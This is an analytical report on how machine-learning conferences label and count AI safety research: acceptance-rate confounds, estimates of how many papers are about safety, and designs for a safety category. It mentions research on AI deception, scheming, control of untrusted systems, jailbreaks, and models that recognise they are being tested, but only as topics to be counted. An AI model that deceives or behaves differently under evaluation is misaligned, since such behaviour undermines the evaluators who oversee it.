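An average can also hide large differences within an area. Suppose the 1,512 papers consist of 600 on alignment and the safety of language models, accepted at 35%, and 912 on privacy, fairness and watermarks, accepted at 22%. (These numbers are invented.) ICLR would accept 210 of the first group and about 201 of the second, for an overall rate of 27%. The area would look ordinary, although the first group did better than the conference average and the second did worse.

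The area's acceptance rate can also change when neither group's rate does. If the next year brought 912 papers on alignment and 600 on the other subjects, accepted at the same rates as before, the area's rate would rise to almost 30%. Someone might well conclude that ICLR had become more likely to accept safety research, when only the mix of submissions had changed.

### A gap between areas and an effect of the label

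The effect of the label on a paper is the difference between its chance of acceptance in the safety area and its chance in the area where the authors would otherwise have submitted it. Nobody can observe both for the same submission. The gap between two areas therefore mixes two things:

observed gap = effect of the label + difference between the papers.

For example, suppose ICLR accepts 24% of papers in the safety area and 28% of all others. If it would have accepted 25% of the safety papers had they been submitted to other areas, the label lowers their acceptance rate by one point, and the other three points come from differences between the papers. If it would have accepted only 20% of them, the label raises their rate by four points, even though the safety area has the lower acceptance rate.

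Comparing only papers with the same reviewer scores removes some of the differences between them, but it can also remove part of the category's effect. If the label leads to less suitable reviewers, who give lower scores, then the scores already include that effect. A same-score comparison can detect a difference in how area chairs treat papers, but it would largely miss a difference in how reviewers treat them.

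### What else could produce a gap

Authors' experience is probably one of the most important alternative explanations for a difference in acceptance rates. *What we learned from NeurIPS 2019 data* (NeurIPS, 2019) reports that papers with no author invited to the program committee made up close to 30% of submissions. About 10% of them were accepted, compared with 21.6% of all submissions. Senior area chairs had 34.78% of their submissions accepted. Reviewers were as eager to bid on papers without an invited author as on other papers.

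These figures imply a rate of about 26.6% for everyone else's papers. An area where outsiders wrote 45% of the papers would then have an acceptance rate of about 19%, about 2.5 points below the conference average, even if its label had no effect. Safety research may attract more newcomers to academic publishing than older fields do, though it also attracts researchers from large AI companies. A fair comparison, particularly one across years, needs to account for the authors' past acceptances. ICLR's 2027 limit on papers by new authors may also change who submits to each area.

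An author's institution can also affect a paper's chances, despite anonymous review. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. Almost all of the gap came from papers posted as preprints before the decision, which let readers find out who wrote them. An area where preprints are common might show a similar gap for reasons unrelated to its subject.

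Acceptance rates also vary by topic, even within the same area. Xu, Dai and colleagues sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics by their titles and abstracts. Among the 146 largest topics, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. A category that contains several low-rate topics will have a low rate, even if the choice of category has no effect on a paper's chances.

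Some of these differences follow fashion. Xu, Dai and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics, such as language models that judge other models' answers, with ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking, such as graph neural networks. The fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% in 2025, against 27.5% for the others. In 2026 the gap narrowed to 32.5% against 24.6%. The acceptance rate for papers on reducing language models' false statements, a subject close to safety, fell from 41.0% to 28.7% in one year, while the number of papers rose from 39 to 108. The advantage of being a new subject may have faded, or the later papers may have been weaker. Either way, a high acceptance rate for safety papers in one year might be due more to their being about language models than to their being about safety.

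Authors withdraw papers partly because of the reviews they receive. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers in 2025 but only 0.5% of the top tenth. If a label led to harsher reviews, more authors would withdraw, and the acceptance rate among papers with a decision would understate the harm. It is therefore safer to keep reviewed papers in the denominator even if their authors later withdrew them.

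Finally, authors choose their paper's primary area. If they think one area is easier, they may send weaker work there, which would lower its acceptance rate until it no longer looked easy. Xu, Dai and colleagues write that authors already choose areas to improve their chances. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, and it could raise or lower an area's acceptance rate.

### Evidence from NeurIPS 2019 and since

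The 2019 NeurIPS program chairs also compared acceptance rates by primary subject area. They found statistically significant differences between the areas with the most submissions and those with the fewest. They suggested this might be because the largest areas also attract a larger share of weak submissions.

The chairs offered this as one possibility and didn't test it. It is plausible, since a popular subject may attract people who have little background in it, but larger areas might also have had too few experienced reviewers, or more authors who were new to NeurIPS. The data are also seven years old and come from a conference with 6,743 submissions, so they are weak evidence of how either conference treats safety papers now.

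Later ICLR data give the explanation mixed support. If rapid growth brought in weak papers, acceptance rates should have fallen most in the fastest-growing areas. Xu, Dai and colleagues found almost no relationship between growth and changes in acceptance rate from 2024 to 2026 (a correlation of −0.05). Submissions to datasets and benchmarks grew by 459%, but the area's acceptance rate fell by only 3.6 percentage points. However, this evidence concerns growth, and an area can be large without growing quickly.

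ICLR as a whole looks more like what the chairs described. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of reviewed papers grew by a factor of 2.4, and the share with an average rating of 6 or more fell from 21% to 13%. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the new papers were weaker or reviewers had become more reluctant to give high ratings.

The best evidence that a paper's topic matters beyond its scores also comes from Xu, Dai and colleagues. They found that predictions of a paper's decision from its score and year improved when they added its topics. In their strictest version, which counts each paper once, the test statistic was 180.4, compared with an average of 146 expected by chance (p = 0.028). The difference between topics seems real but modest compared with the noise.

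Among papers with an average score near 5, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.2 points in 2026. Chance could account for much of this. If every topic had 100 papers at that score and the same underlying acceptance rate of 50%, the median gap would still be about 4.8 points. Xu, Dai and colleagues also report a much larger gap at that score, with an acceptance rate of 52.6% for the five most successful topics and 6.6% for the five least successful. This compares the extremes of 55 topics over six years with different standards, and they warn that it isn't typical.

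They also found that the primary area authors choose helped predict the decision, even after allowing for the year and score. They don't report a rate for the safety area, but they name a label for societal considerations and fairness, used only in 2024, as one of the three with the most extreme disadvantages. They add that unclear definitions may be partly responsible. Without the size of the gap or the number of papers, this is little more than a reason to look more closely at 2024.

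Any disadvantage in 2024 also might not have lasted. The acceptance rate for learning on graphs was 4.9 points above the ICLR average in 2024 and 5.9 points below it in 2026. Because an area's rate can shift by almost 11 points relative to the average in two years, one year's rate for the safety area is a poor basis for advice to authors.

None of this shows that changing a paper's primary area would change its chances. The main analysis assigns topics based on the text of the papers, so a deception study gets the same topic whichever area its authors choose.

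### The problem with ICLR 2026

ICLR 2026 is the largest year with complete decisions, but the hardest to interpret because ICLR reset the scores and changed the area chairs after the OpenReview leak.

In a normal year, the discussion changes the scores a good deal. The average score at ICLR 2025 rose from 4.78 to 5.14 during the discussion period. Arbuzov and colleagues found that, among papers that stayed in until the decision, reviewers raised 30% of their ratings and lowered 1.5%. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that authors' replies were especially valuable for borderline papers.

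The public scores for 2026 don't reflect the discussion between reviewers and authors, although the new area chairs could read the discussion that had already happened. If reviewers often misunderstood safety papers until the authors persuaded them, those papers would have ended up with higher scores in 2025. In 2026 their scores would have stayed low while area chairs accepted some of them anyway, so area chairs would have appeared to favour safety papers.

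The reassignment to new area chairs could also have weakened or removed an effect that exists in other years, if the original chairs knew the subject better. ICLR's reassuring comparison with earlier years covered the whole conference, so it could miss a change in one area.

The 2026 data are still usable. Counts of submissions and acceptances don't depend on the scores, and Ibrahim and colleagues again found the gap between institutions that year. It makes sense to analyse 2026 separately, compare it with the first-round scores from earlier years, and check that conclusions hold without it.

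### Comparing similar papers in different areas

The most practical design for an outsider is to pair very similar papers from the same year, one submitted in the safety area and one elsewhere. There should be plenty of candidates, since PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) found signs of safety or alignment work in 953 of 5,410 posters. A study would also need rejected and withdrawn papers.

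A researcher could use the text-comparison software that conferences use to match papers with reviewers. For each paper in the safety area, such as one on jailbreaks, the software would find the most similar paper filed under language models. The researcher would then check that both papers' authors have similar records, and compare how often ICLR accepted the matched papers in each area.

Only pairs in which one paper succeeded and the other didn't provide evidence about the label. The test is whether the safety-area paper succeeded in more or fewer than half of those pairs.

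This would take a lot of pairs, because review is so noisy. In the simulations of Arbuzov and colleagues, which accept 32% of papers, a second set of reviewers at ICLR 2026 would accept only 52% of the same papers again. Two identical papers would therefore get different decisions about

2 × 0.32 × (1 − 0.524) ≈ 30%

of the time, even without any effect of the label. At that level of noise, a study would need about 240 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten points, and about 2,700 pairs for three points. An author who had one paper rejected under safety and a similar one accepted under language models has learned almost nothing about the areas.

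The larger difficulty is that authors had reasons for choosing different areas. Two papers on jailbreaks may have nearly the same abstract even though one contributes a new attack and the other a better account of how language models work. Specialists could help by reading a sample of the pairs, without seeing the labels or the decisions, and removing those that differ in an important way.

Even a convincing gap in acceptance rates at equal scores would not show whether area chairs were unfair or had noticed something the scores missed. Ibrahim and colleagues addressed this by tracking how papers did after the decision. If a conference holds one group to a higher standard, that group's accepted papers should later do better than other accepted papers with the same scores, and the same should be true of its rejected papers. They ran 27 such tests for institution, country and gender, using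 measures such as citations and where rejected papers were eventually published. None supported the idea that a group had faced a higher standard.

The same approach could work for areas, but citation habits differ a lot by subject. A paper on language models may collect more citations than an equally good proof about privacy, so the researcher would have to compare papers on the same topic filed under different labels.

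### Using a change of wording

Conferences sometimes rename a submission area. This moves some papers to another area for reasons unrelated to their quality, which makes the change a natural experiment.

ICLR may have provided one, if its submission form first named alignment in 2025. Xu, Dai and colleagues found the label for societal considerations and fairness only in the 2024 records, which suggests that ICLR changed the form for 2025. Researchers submitting papers on alignment training would then have had a clearer reason to choose the area that year.

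Suppose the acceptance rate for papers on alignment training, wherever their authors filed them, rose from 30% to 34%, while the rate for similar topics unaffected by the wording rose from 31% to 32%. The estimated effect of the new wording is

(34 − 30) − (32 − 31) = 3 points.

If the new title moved 30% of the alignment papers into the safety area and affected only those papers, the effect on each would be 3/0.3 = 10 points.

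This study could detect only a very large effect, because with 500 papers in each group in each year, the 95% interval around the 3 points would extend about 8 points either side. It also assumes that the alignment papers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison topics. That is doubtful, because alignment training was changing quickly in those years, as were language models in general. Data from before 2024 could show whether the two groups had followed the same trend until then.

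NeurIPS created a similar opportunity when it dropped safety from its public topic list for 2026, but only the conference has the records to use it properly.

### Random assignment

A conference could avoid most of these problems by choosing the label at random. Authors would name two areas that suit their paper, and the software would pick one to use for matching reviewers, assigning an area chair and displaying the paper. The two groups of papers would then have similar authors, topics and quality on average, so a difference in their acceptance rates would be an effect of the label.

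If about 27% of papers are accepted, the study would need roughly 2,500 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point effect, and about 7,000 for a three-point effect. The safety area alone is too small for this in most years, but a conference could include several areas or combine two years. By early November, 40,458 submissions to ICLR 2027 had public ratings.

Both conferences have run experiments on this scale. In a large randomised study in 2025, ICLR gave some reviewers automated feedback on their reviews. Authors' replies to reviewers selected for feedback were 48 words longer on average. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees, and the committees' average scores correlated at only 0.58 before discussion and 0.59 after it.

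Organisers could use the two-committee method to test labels directly by sending each paper to one committee as a safety paper and to the other under its second area. This would require twice as many reviews and a rule for papers on which the committees disagreed, but it would compare the same paper under both labels. The organisers could also see whether any effect came from different reviewers, different scores from similar reviewers, or different decisions at the same scores.

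Authors might object to an experiment that could get their papers rejected. Including only volunteers who consider both areas suitable would partly address this, but the results might not apply to authors who feel strongly about where their paper belongs.

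## How much safety research the category makes visible

The number of papers in the ICLR safety area shows how many authors chose that label. It is a poor measure of how much safety research there is, because many papers in the area are about other subjects and many safety papers are in other areas.

### The count for ICLR 2026

In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, the forum user root counted 1,512 papers in the ICLR safety area, or 7.7% of 19,658 submissions. Safety was the fourth-largest area, after foundation models (3,962), applications such as computer vision (3,458) and generative models (1,841). It was 16 papers ahead of datasets and benchmarks, so a small correction to the counts could move it to fifth.

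The post isn't an ideal source, because it summarises a longer analysis and gives the number of reviewers as about 100,000, more than four times ICLR's own figure. ICLR doesn't appear to publish submissions by area.

The count of 1,512 is plausible given the number of accepted papers. *AI CV top conference paper distribution* (2026), a compilation based on OpenReview's records, lists 755 accepted papers in the area for 2025 and 2026 together, or 8.3% of the 9,054 papers ICLR accepted in those years. The area again ranks fourth.

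Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of submissions for 2024 or 2025. The conference as a whole grew from 7,262 submissions in 2024 to 11,603 in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, according to ICLR's fact sheets. If the safety area had grown at the same rate, it would have had about 560 papers in 2024 and 900 in 2025. Anyone could count the 2025 papers using the copy of that year's records on Hugging Face. The 2024 number would be harder to interpret, because the area seems to have had a different title.

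The compilation doesn't divide its 755 accepted papers by year, so they don't show whether the area grew faster than the conference. If ICLR accepted papers in the area at its average rate in both years, about 414 of them are from 2026 and 341 from 2025. The area would then have received about 1,070 submissions in 2025 and grown by 41%, compared with 68% for the conference. But if the area's acceptance rate in 2026 was 32% instead of the average 27.4%, the area received about 850 submissions in 2025 and grew by 78%.

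### Correcting the count

Let L be the number of papers with the label, p the share of them that are really safety papers, and r the share of all safety papers that carry the label. If N is the total number of safety papers, the number inside the area equals both L × p and N × r, so

N = L × p / r.

About six of the 18 papers in the sorted ICLR 2026 sample were mainly about safety, which suggests that p is around one third. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% interval would run from 16% to 56%. Nobody appears to have measured r. If half of all safety papers carry the label,

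N = 1,512 × 0.333 / 0.5 ≈ 1,008,

or 5.1% of submissions. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Share of labelled papers that are about safety (p) | r = 30% | r = 50% | r = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,008 | 605 | 378 |
| 33% | 1,680 | 1,008 | 630 |
| 50% | 2,520 | 1,512 | 945 |

When p and r are equal, the errors cancel and the label gives the right total, but the labeled papers would still be a bad list of safety papers. If both were 50%, half of the labeled papers would be about something else, and 756 safety papers would be missing.

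Estimating r from a random sample takes a lot of reading. If 7% of submissions are about safety, a sample of 500 abstracts would contain only about 35 safety papers, and the estimate of r could be off by 17 points either way. Having a language model screen every abstract and then checking its selections by hand would take less reading.

A change in p or r can also look like a trend in research. If researchers wrote 1,000 safety papers in each of two years and r rose from 40% to 50%, the area would gain 100 papers without any growth in research. This might happen if the submission form had started to list alignment.

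### Counting by keyword

Keyword searches can find safety papers in any submission area. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both.

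The result depends heavily on the terms. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) compared Roytburg and Miller's classification with one made by a language model that read titles and abstracts using a narrower definition of safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had put under safety, the model classified only 27% as safety. It put 31% under reliability (which covers much of the research on robustness and uncertainty), 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Silva explains that the general machine learning papers used safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

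Counting authors' keywords introduces different errors. *AI CV top conference paper distribution* lists "safety" as a keyword of 781 papers in the ICLR safety area, more than the area contains. The software apparently split the area's title at its commas and counted the pieces as keywords. Without those pieces, "safety" appears only 26 times and "Safety" 28 times. Many other authors presumably chose more specific keywords, such as "jailbreak", which an exact search for "safety" would miss.

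PIRA Blog found signs of safety or alignment work in 17.6% of ICLR 2026 posters, about twice the label's share of accepted papers. Its 12 groups overlap, and their shares add up to 227%, so a paper is in more than two groups on average. This kind of count helps estimate how many papers touch on safety, but it will include many whose main question is something else.

### Counting by reading abstracts

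Two studies from 2026 used language models to classify every accepted paper by its main focus. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong, covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Silva's study covers 69,290 papers from those three conferences and seven others, including three on AI ethics.

| Year | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety papers | Share | Share at Silva's ten conferences |
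|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – |

The number of safety papers is much better evidence of growth than the label. It doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the total number of accepted papers at the three conferences rose by 38%. The largest jump came a year earlier, after ChatGPT had made language models a mass-market product.

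The two studies' results agree closely, but they may share mistakes because they cover many of the same papers, both used DeepSeek models, and both sorted papers into nearly the same four classes. Silva tested the labels with a model from another company. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged under safety or ethics, but only 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. A human who read the 34 disagreements about centrality sided with the original model in 29.

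False positives matter most in the early years. A model that wrongly labeled 0.3% of ordinary papers as safety would produce nearly all of the 2019 total but barely change the 2026 share. The recent shares are therefore more reliable than the claim of a 25-fold increase, which is measured from a baseline of nine papers.

The results also allow a rough estimate of r. If ICLR's share of safety papers matched the average for the three conferences, it accepted about 225 in 2025 and 447 in 2026, or 672 in total. It accepted 755 papers with the label, so

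p / r = N / L = 672 / 755 ≈ 0.89.

If p is one third, r is about 37%, so most safety papers don't carry the label. Interpretability is a large part of the reason, because it makes up 28% of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* but has its own area at ICLR. The estimate also combines two definitions of safety, since a person sorted the 18 papers behind p and a model sorted the rest.

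The label works better as a count of all the subjects in its title. At the machine learning and language conferences in Silva's study, 6.4% of the 2025 papers were about safety and 4.2% were about ethics, which included fairness and privacy. Leaving out interpretability brings the total to about 8.5%, close to the 8.3% of accepted ICLR papers with the label. The two counts probably include some different papers, but the category's size looks about right for the subjects it names.

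Some of the risks that people associate with AI safety receive little work, which neither the label nor the overall share shows. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong study, 34 were mainly about scheming and deception and nine about controlling untrusted systems. The student's paper on test detection would belong to a group of a few dozen papers over eight years, although it was submitted to an area that received 1,512 papers in one year. The true amount of work is larger because many researchers in these subjects publish in workshops, preprints and blog posts, which both studies exclude.

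Studies that define safety research more broadly find different trends. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences and found a 29% increase, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of safety papers in the LessWrong study more than tripled. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a trained classifier and a very broad definition, and estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research up to 2023.

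### Who uses the label

Readers can filter Paper Copilot's table of ICLR papers by session or area, and they can view papers by topic on the ICLR and NeurIPS websites. It is unclear whether those topics are the primary areas that authors chose. There are no public figures on how many people browse by area or topic on these sites or on OpenReview.

People who write about research trends use the label. A post by root took the safety area's 7.7% share as a sign that security is becoming a default part of AI system design. The figure can't support that conclusion, because the area includes work on subjects such as watermarks and fairness, and the post gives no earlier share for comparison.

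The best-documented way organisers use primary areas is the NeurIPS plan to group area chairs by subject, which affects review more than visibility. Neither conference appears to have said that it uses primary areas to plan talks or poster sessions, though doing so would be convenient. If one did, a deception paper might be placed among privacy papers, where few people interested in deception would see it.

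Some of the most visible safety work probably gets little of its visibility from the category label. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* won one of three outstanding paper awards at ICLR 2025. According to ICLR (2025), the committee started with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally highly, and ranked the finalists on qualities such as theoretical insight and practical impact. The listed criteria did not include subject area. Researchers also organised a safety meet-up at the conference, open to people working on alignment, interpretability and robustness. They expected at least 150 people, and wrote on the ICLR website that earlier meet-ups had drawn 150 to 300.

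There seems to be no evidence that students use the label to choose a research field or supervisor, or that hiring committees consider it. A CV usually lists a paper's title and conference but not its primary area, so a committee would have to look it up.

There is no evidence that funders rely on the category, and some evidence that people who want to count safety papers use other sources. The LessWrong study's creators wrote that they couldn't find a dataset that measured safety papers at the main conferences, so they built one with a grant from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. They also searched the papers' acknowledgements and found that 120 credited Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research. A funder can use the same method to find the work it paid for, whatever submission area the authors chose.

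### If safety has no label

The NeurIPS 2026 topic list does not include safety, which could make the subject less visible to newcomers. If the submission form has no safety option either, nobody can make even a rough count of safety papers by area.

The growth figures give some support to the opposite reading, that safety no longer needs its own topic because researchers in every area now work on it. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have similar shares of safety papers, although they have divided the subject up differently. Safety research at NeurIPS grew fast while the only topic for it on the public list was a broad social and economic one. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 393 papers in that area, 7.4% of the main track, but the keywords authors chose most often were about interpretability, privacy and fairness. Neither "safety" nor "alignment" was in the top ten.

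Safety research has also spread beyond the organisations that specialise in it. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the LessWrong study tracks. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The newer authors may be more likely to see themselves as language model or reinforcement learning researchers and to submit their papers to those areas. For example, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, from ICML 2026, lists "AI Safety" as a keyword but large language models as its area, according to the records on Hugging Face, even though ICML's 2025 categories included one for safety.

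But this is evidence that safety papers are numerous and come from many places, not that they are spread through every area. The 2026 studies found that a few subjects dominate. Papers on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's data, and most of them would fall under two or three NeurIPS topics. NeurIPS also seems unlikely to have dropped the word because safety had spread, since it removed fairness and privacy from the list in the same edit.

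One could test directly whether safety research is spreading across ICLR's areas by matching the language model's public classifications of 2025 and 2026 papers with the papers' primary areas. If it is spreading, the share of safety papers outside the safety area should have risen, and those papers should appear in more areas than before.

Spreading safety papers across other submission areas may be bad for the smallest safety subjects, even if it is good for safety research as a whole. Interpretability has enough papers to be easy to find anywhere, but the few papers a year on deception or control would be scattered among thousands on language models, and readers would have to know what to search for.

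## How a conference could draw the category

A program chair can put safety on the submission form in four main ways: within one broad area, as one of several narrower areas under a shared heading, as a tag that authors can add to a paper in any area, or as a separate track. For a conference as large as ICLR, a few narrower areas plus a tag would probably work best. The areas would help chairs find reviewers, and the tag would let them count the safety papers that authors submit to other areas.

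### One broad area

ICLR's design, which puts alignment in the same area as fairness and privacy, is the easiest to run. An author whose paper is about both biased and unsafe answers doesn't have to choose between two categories. With 1,512 submissions in 2026, the area is also large enough to handle sudden changes. If the number of jailbreak papers doubled in a year, the conference could reassign area chairs within the area without changing the submission form. Subjects with very few papers, such as deception, need to be part of a larger category.

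The label's main failure is that it reveals little about what a reviewer knows. In the matching case with four reviewers, the student's paper on test detection went to a privacy researcher instead of someone who works on AI agents because of the area bonus. A conference can reduce this problem by sorting papers within the area by their text. Sorting doesn't help anyone who wants to count safety research, since only about a third of the sampled papers in the area were mainly about safety.

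### Narrower areas under a shared heading

ICML has a two-level list of subject areas. Its 2026 records on Hugging Face contain 84 area values, most of which combine a heading with a narrower subject. The options under "social aspects" included safety, security, and a combined area for accountability, transparency and interpretability. Robustness was under deep learning. None of the first 100 records has an area named for alignment, privacy or fairness, though the full list may include them. ICML's public topic list is much coarser. It groups safety, fairness, privacy and several other subjects under "trustworthy machine learning", according to AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, a copy of the call for papers.

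Narrower areas can fix the matching problem. Suppose the conference in the small case makes safety and privacy separate areas, and the deception and privacy researchers each choose their own subject. The software again adds 1 when a reviewer's area matches the paper's.

| Paper and its area | Deception | AI agents | Privacy | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test detection (safety) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
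| Agent monitoring (language models) | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Privacy proof (privacy) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The best valid assignment now gives the student's paper to the deception researcher and the AI agents researcher, which raises the total affinity from 3.8 to 4.3. The conference would lose this gain if the software also added 0.5 when a reviewer and a paper shared only the heading. The privacy researcher's score for the student's paper would then rise to 0.9, above the AI agents researcher's 0.7, and the total affinity would fall back to 3.8.

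The weakness of this design is that similar papers end up in different places. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* was under large language models despite the safety area, while *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, which is also about training on human preferences, was under language, speech and dialogue. Other subjects among the first 100 records were just as scattered:

| Subject | Safety | Other areas |
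|---|---|---|
| False statements by language models | 1 | Large language models (2), robustness (1) |
| Detection of AI-generated or fake images | 1 | Computer vision (2) |
| Jailbreaks and other attacks | 0 | Security (2) |
| Training on human preferences | 0 | Large language models (1), language, speech and dialogue (1) |

Only two of the 100 papers were in the safety area, and neither was about alignment. The records list accepted papers in order of submission number, so they aren't a random sample, but they show that a narrow label doesn't necessarily collect the papers it was made for. The leftover category is unreliable too, since "everything else" under social aspects contains a paper on making language models run faster.

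A long list also makes each area small. If a conference had 19,525 submissions, like ICLR 2026, and 84 areas, the average area would receive 232 papers and need about 19 ACs at 12 papers each. ICML (2026) planned on about seven ACs for each senior area chair (SAC), so such an area would need fewer than three SACs. Besides using areas, ICML matches SACs with ACs by their profiles, and ICML (2026) asks ACs to state their expertise and bid on papers.

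### A tag for papers in any area

If the conference offered a safety tag, a paper on safe reinforcement learning could still go to reinforcement learning reviewers and also count as safety research. The student could choose language models as the primary area, add the tag, and ideally get reviewers from both fields.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language technology conferences, has a similar system. Its *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) lists 26 areas, each with its own keywords. The service planned to use the keywords to match papers with reviewers and to identify growing subjects that might need their own area. In April 2024 it added two areas, for language modelling and human-centred research, though it attributed them to "many requests" rather than keyword counts.

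The list also shows that safety work can be hard to find when it is spread across keywords. Red teaming is under language modelling, adversarial attacks are under interpretability, toxicity is under dialogue systems, and model bias is under ethics. "Safety" isn't a keyword, and "alignment" appears only in the sense of matching words and phrases between texts. Anyone counting safety submissions would have to decide which keywords to include. A conference would do better with one tag that has a written definition, such as "the main question is how to make AI systems safe or aligned", and a short list of subtopics.

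A tag fails if authors use it inconsistently, and they face no penalty for leaving it off or for adding it to a paper that mentions safety only in the introduction. Author-chosen keywords already have this problem, since few papers in the ICLR safety area list "safety" as a keyword. A required yes-or-no question would at least prevent authors from overlooking the tag.

The other difficulty is that nobody is responsible for the tagged papers as a group. Twenty area chairs might each handle one paper on deception without comparing the papers. The conference could ask one or two senior area chairs to read the borderline tagged papers from all areas before the final decisions.

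### A separate track

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest general AI conferences, which has a special track on AI alignment. The track's stated goal is to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

A track can change the criteria as well as the reviewers. In its call for the 2027 track, AAAI (2026) lists five:

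- relevance to AI alignment
- engagement with the existing alignment literature
- a new method, perspective or analysis
- an evaluation good enough to support the paper's aims
- a rigorous study, dataset, benchmark or tool that others can build on

The fifth is new, as AAAI (2025) listed only the first four in its call for the 2026 track. The main track's criteria are more general, and AAAI prefers papers of interest beyond a single branch of AI. That preference could count against a careful study of a problem that only alignment researchers recognise, but it doesn't apply in the special track.

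AAAI also expanded the track's keywords from 12 to 22 for 2027, adding AI control, manipulation and the validity of evaluations. The call covers what happens to measurement when systems recognise a test, which is almost exactly the student's question. The keywords do not include fairness or privacy.

Going by the published tables of contents, the track accepted 66 papers for 2025 (AAAI, 2025) and 106 for 2026 (AAAI, 2026), an increase of 61%. Over the same period, the number of main-track papers under review nearly doubled to about 23,000, as AAAI (2026) reported in its proceedings. AAAI doesn't appear to have published the number of submissions to the alignment track, so the track's acceptance rate is unknown.

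Some of the 2026 papers address central alignment topics, such as *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* and *LieCraft*, a framework for testing deception. Others cover watermarks, social bias and data extraction, and there is one each on Chinese essay writing and the realism of three-dimensional shapes. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-Based Report Generation* may have qualified because the track covers interpretability. The track's narrow title and relevance criterion therefore did not keep its scope narrow.

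The main problem with a separate track is that it splits up papers that reviewers ought to compare. If the alignment track and the main track both receive papers on the same jailbreak defence, different people judge them by different criteria. AAAI doesn't transfer papers between the two tracks. For 2027, authors could withdraw from the main track and resubmit to the alignment track until 21 August, but the main track's first rejections came on 24 September, too late to switch.

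Tracks also change from year to year. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* describes the 2023 track, which covered safety and robustness. By 2024 the track had become "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI", according to the call reproduced by CeRAI, a research centre in India. The alignment track followed in 2025. A count of papers across these years would therefore combine three different categories.

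### A separate journal

The Alignment Journal has its own editors and a much narrower scope. It is meant for work whose significance doesn't depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. Its criteria are correctness, insight and value. To meet the last, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

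The Alignment Journal launched with eight senior editors and seven advisers. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor, whose role is roughly that of an area chair. Researchers can nominate themselves to review papers listed on the website. The journal began with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. To explain the need for a new venue, it described existing academic venues as slow and opaque, and it proposed to match reviewers to papers by expertise and interest.

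Self-nomination may find specialists whom matching software would miss because they have published little. It could also attract the authors' friends and rivals, especially because every submission needs a public preprint that names its authors. How well it works depends largely on how carefully the editors check for conflicts of interest.

Most papers in the ICLR safety area would be a poor fit for the journal, which rejects benchmark and dataset papers without review, as well as attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. It is also unlikely to review work on ethics, governance or security engineering for now. It would probably reject the student's 300 scenarios as a benchmark, but the finding might qualify as a rigorous study of misalignment if the student could explain what it implies about testing in general. A journal like this can complement a conference, since it considers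 substantial expansions of conference papers, but it can't replace a conference's safety category.

### Comparing the designs

Nobody appears to have tested these designs against each other, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases above.

| | Broad area | Narrower areas | Tag | Separate track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer supply | Large but mixed pool | Thin in new subjects | Same pool as before | Depends on recruitment |
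| Expert judgement | Uneven | Good if the boundaries are clear | Good on methods, less certain on safety | Potentially the best |
| Comparison with mainstream work | Fair | Fair | Easiest | Hardest |
| Stability of counts | Stable but hard to interpret | Good if the headings stay the same | Good if authors apply it consistently | Poor if the track changes |
| Risk of isolation | Low | Moderate | Lowest | Highest |

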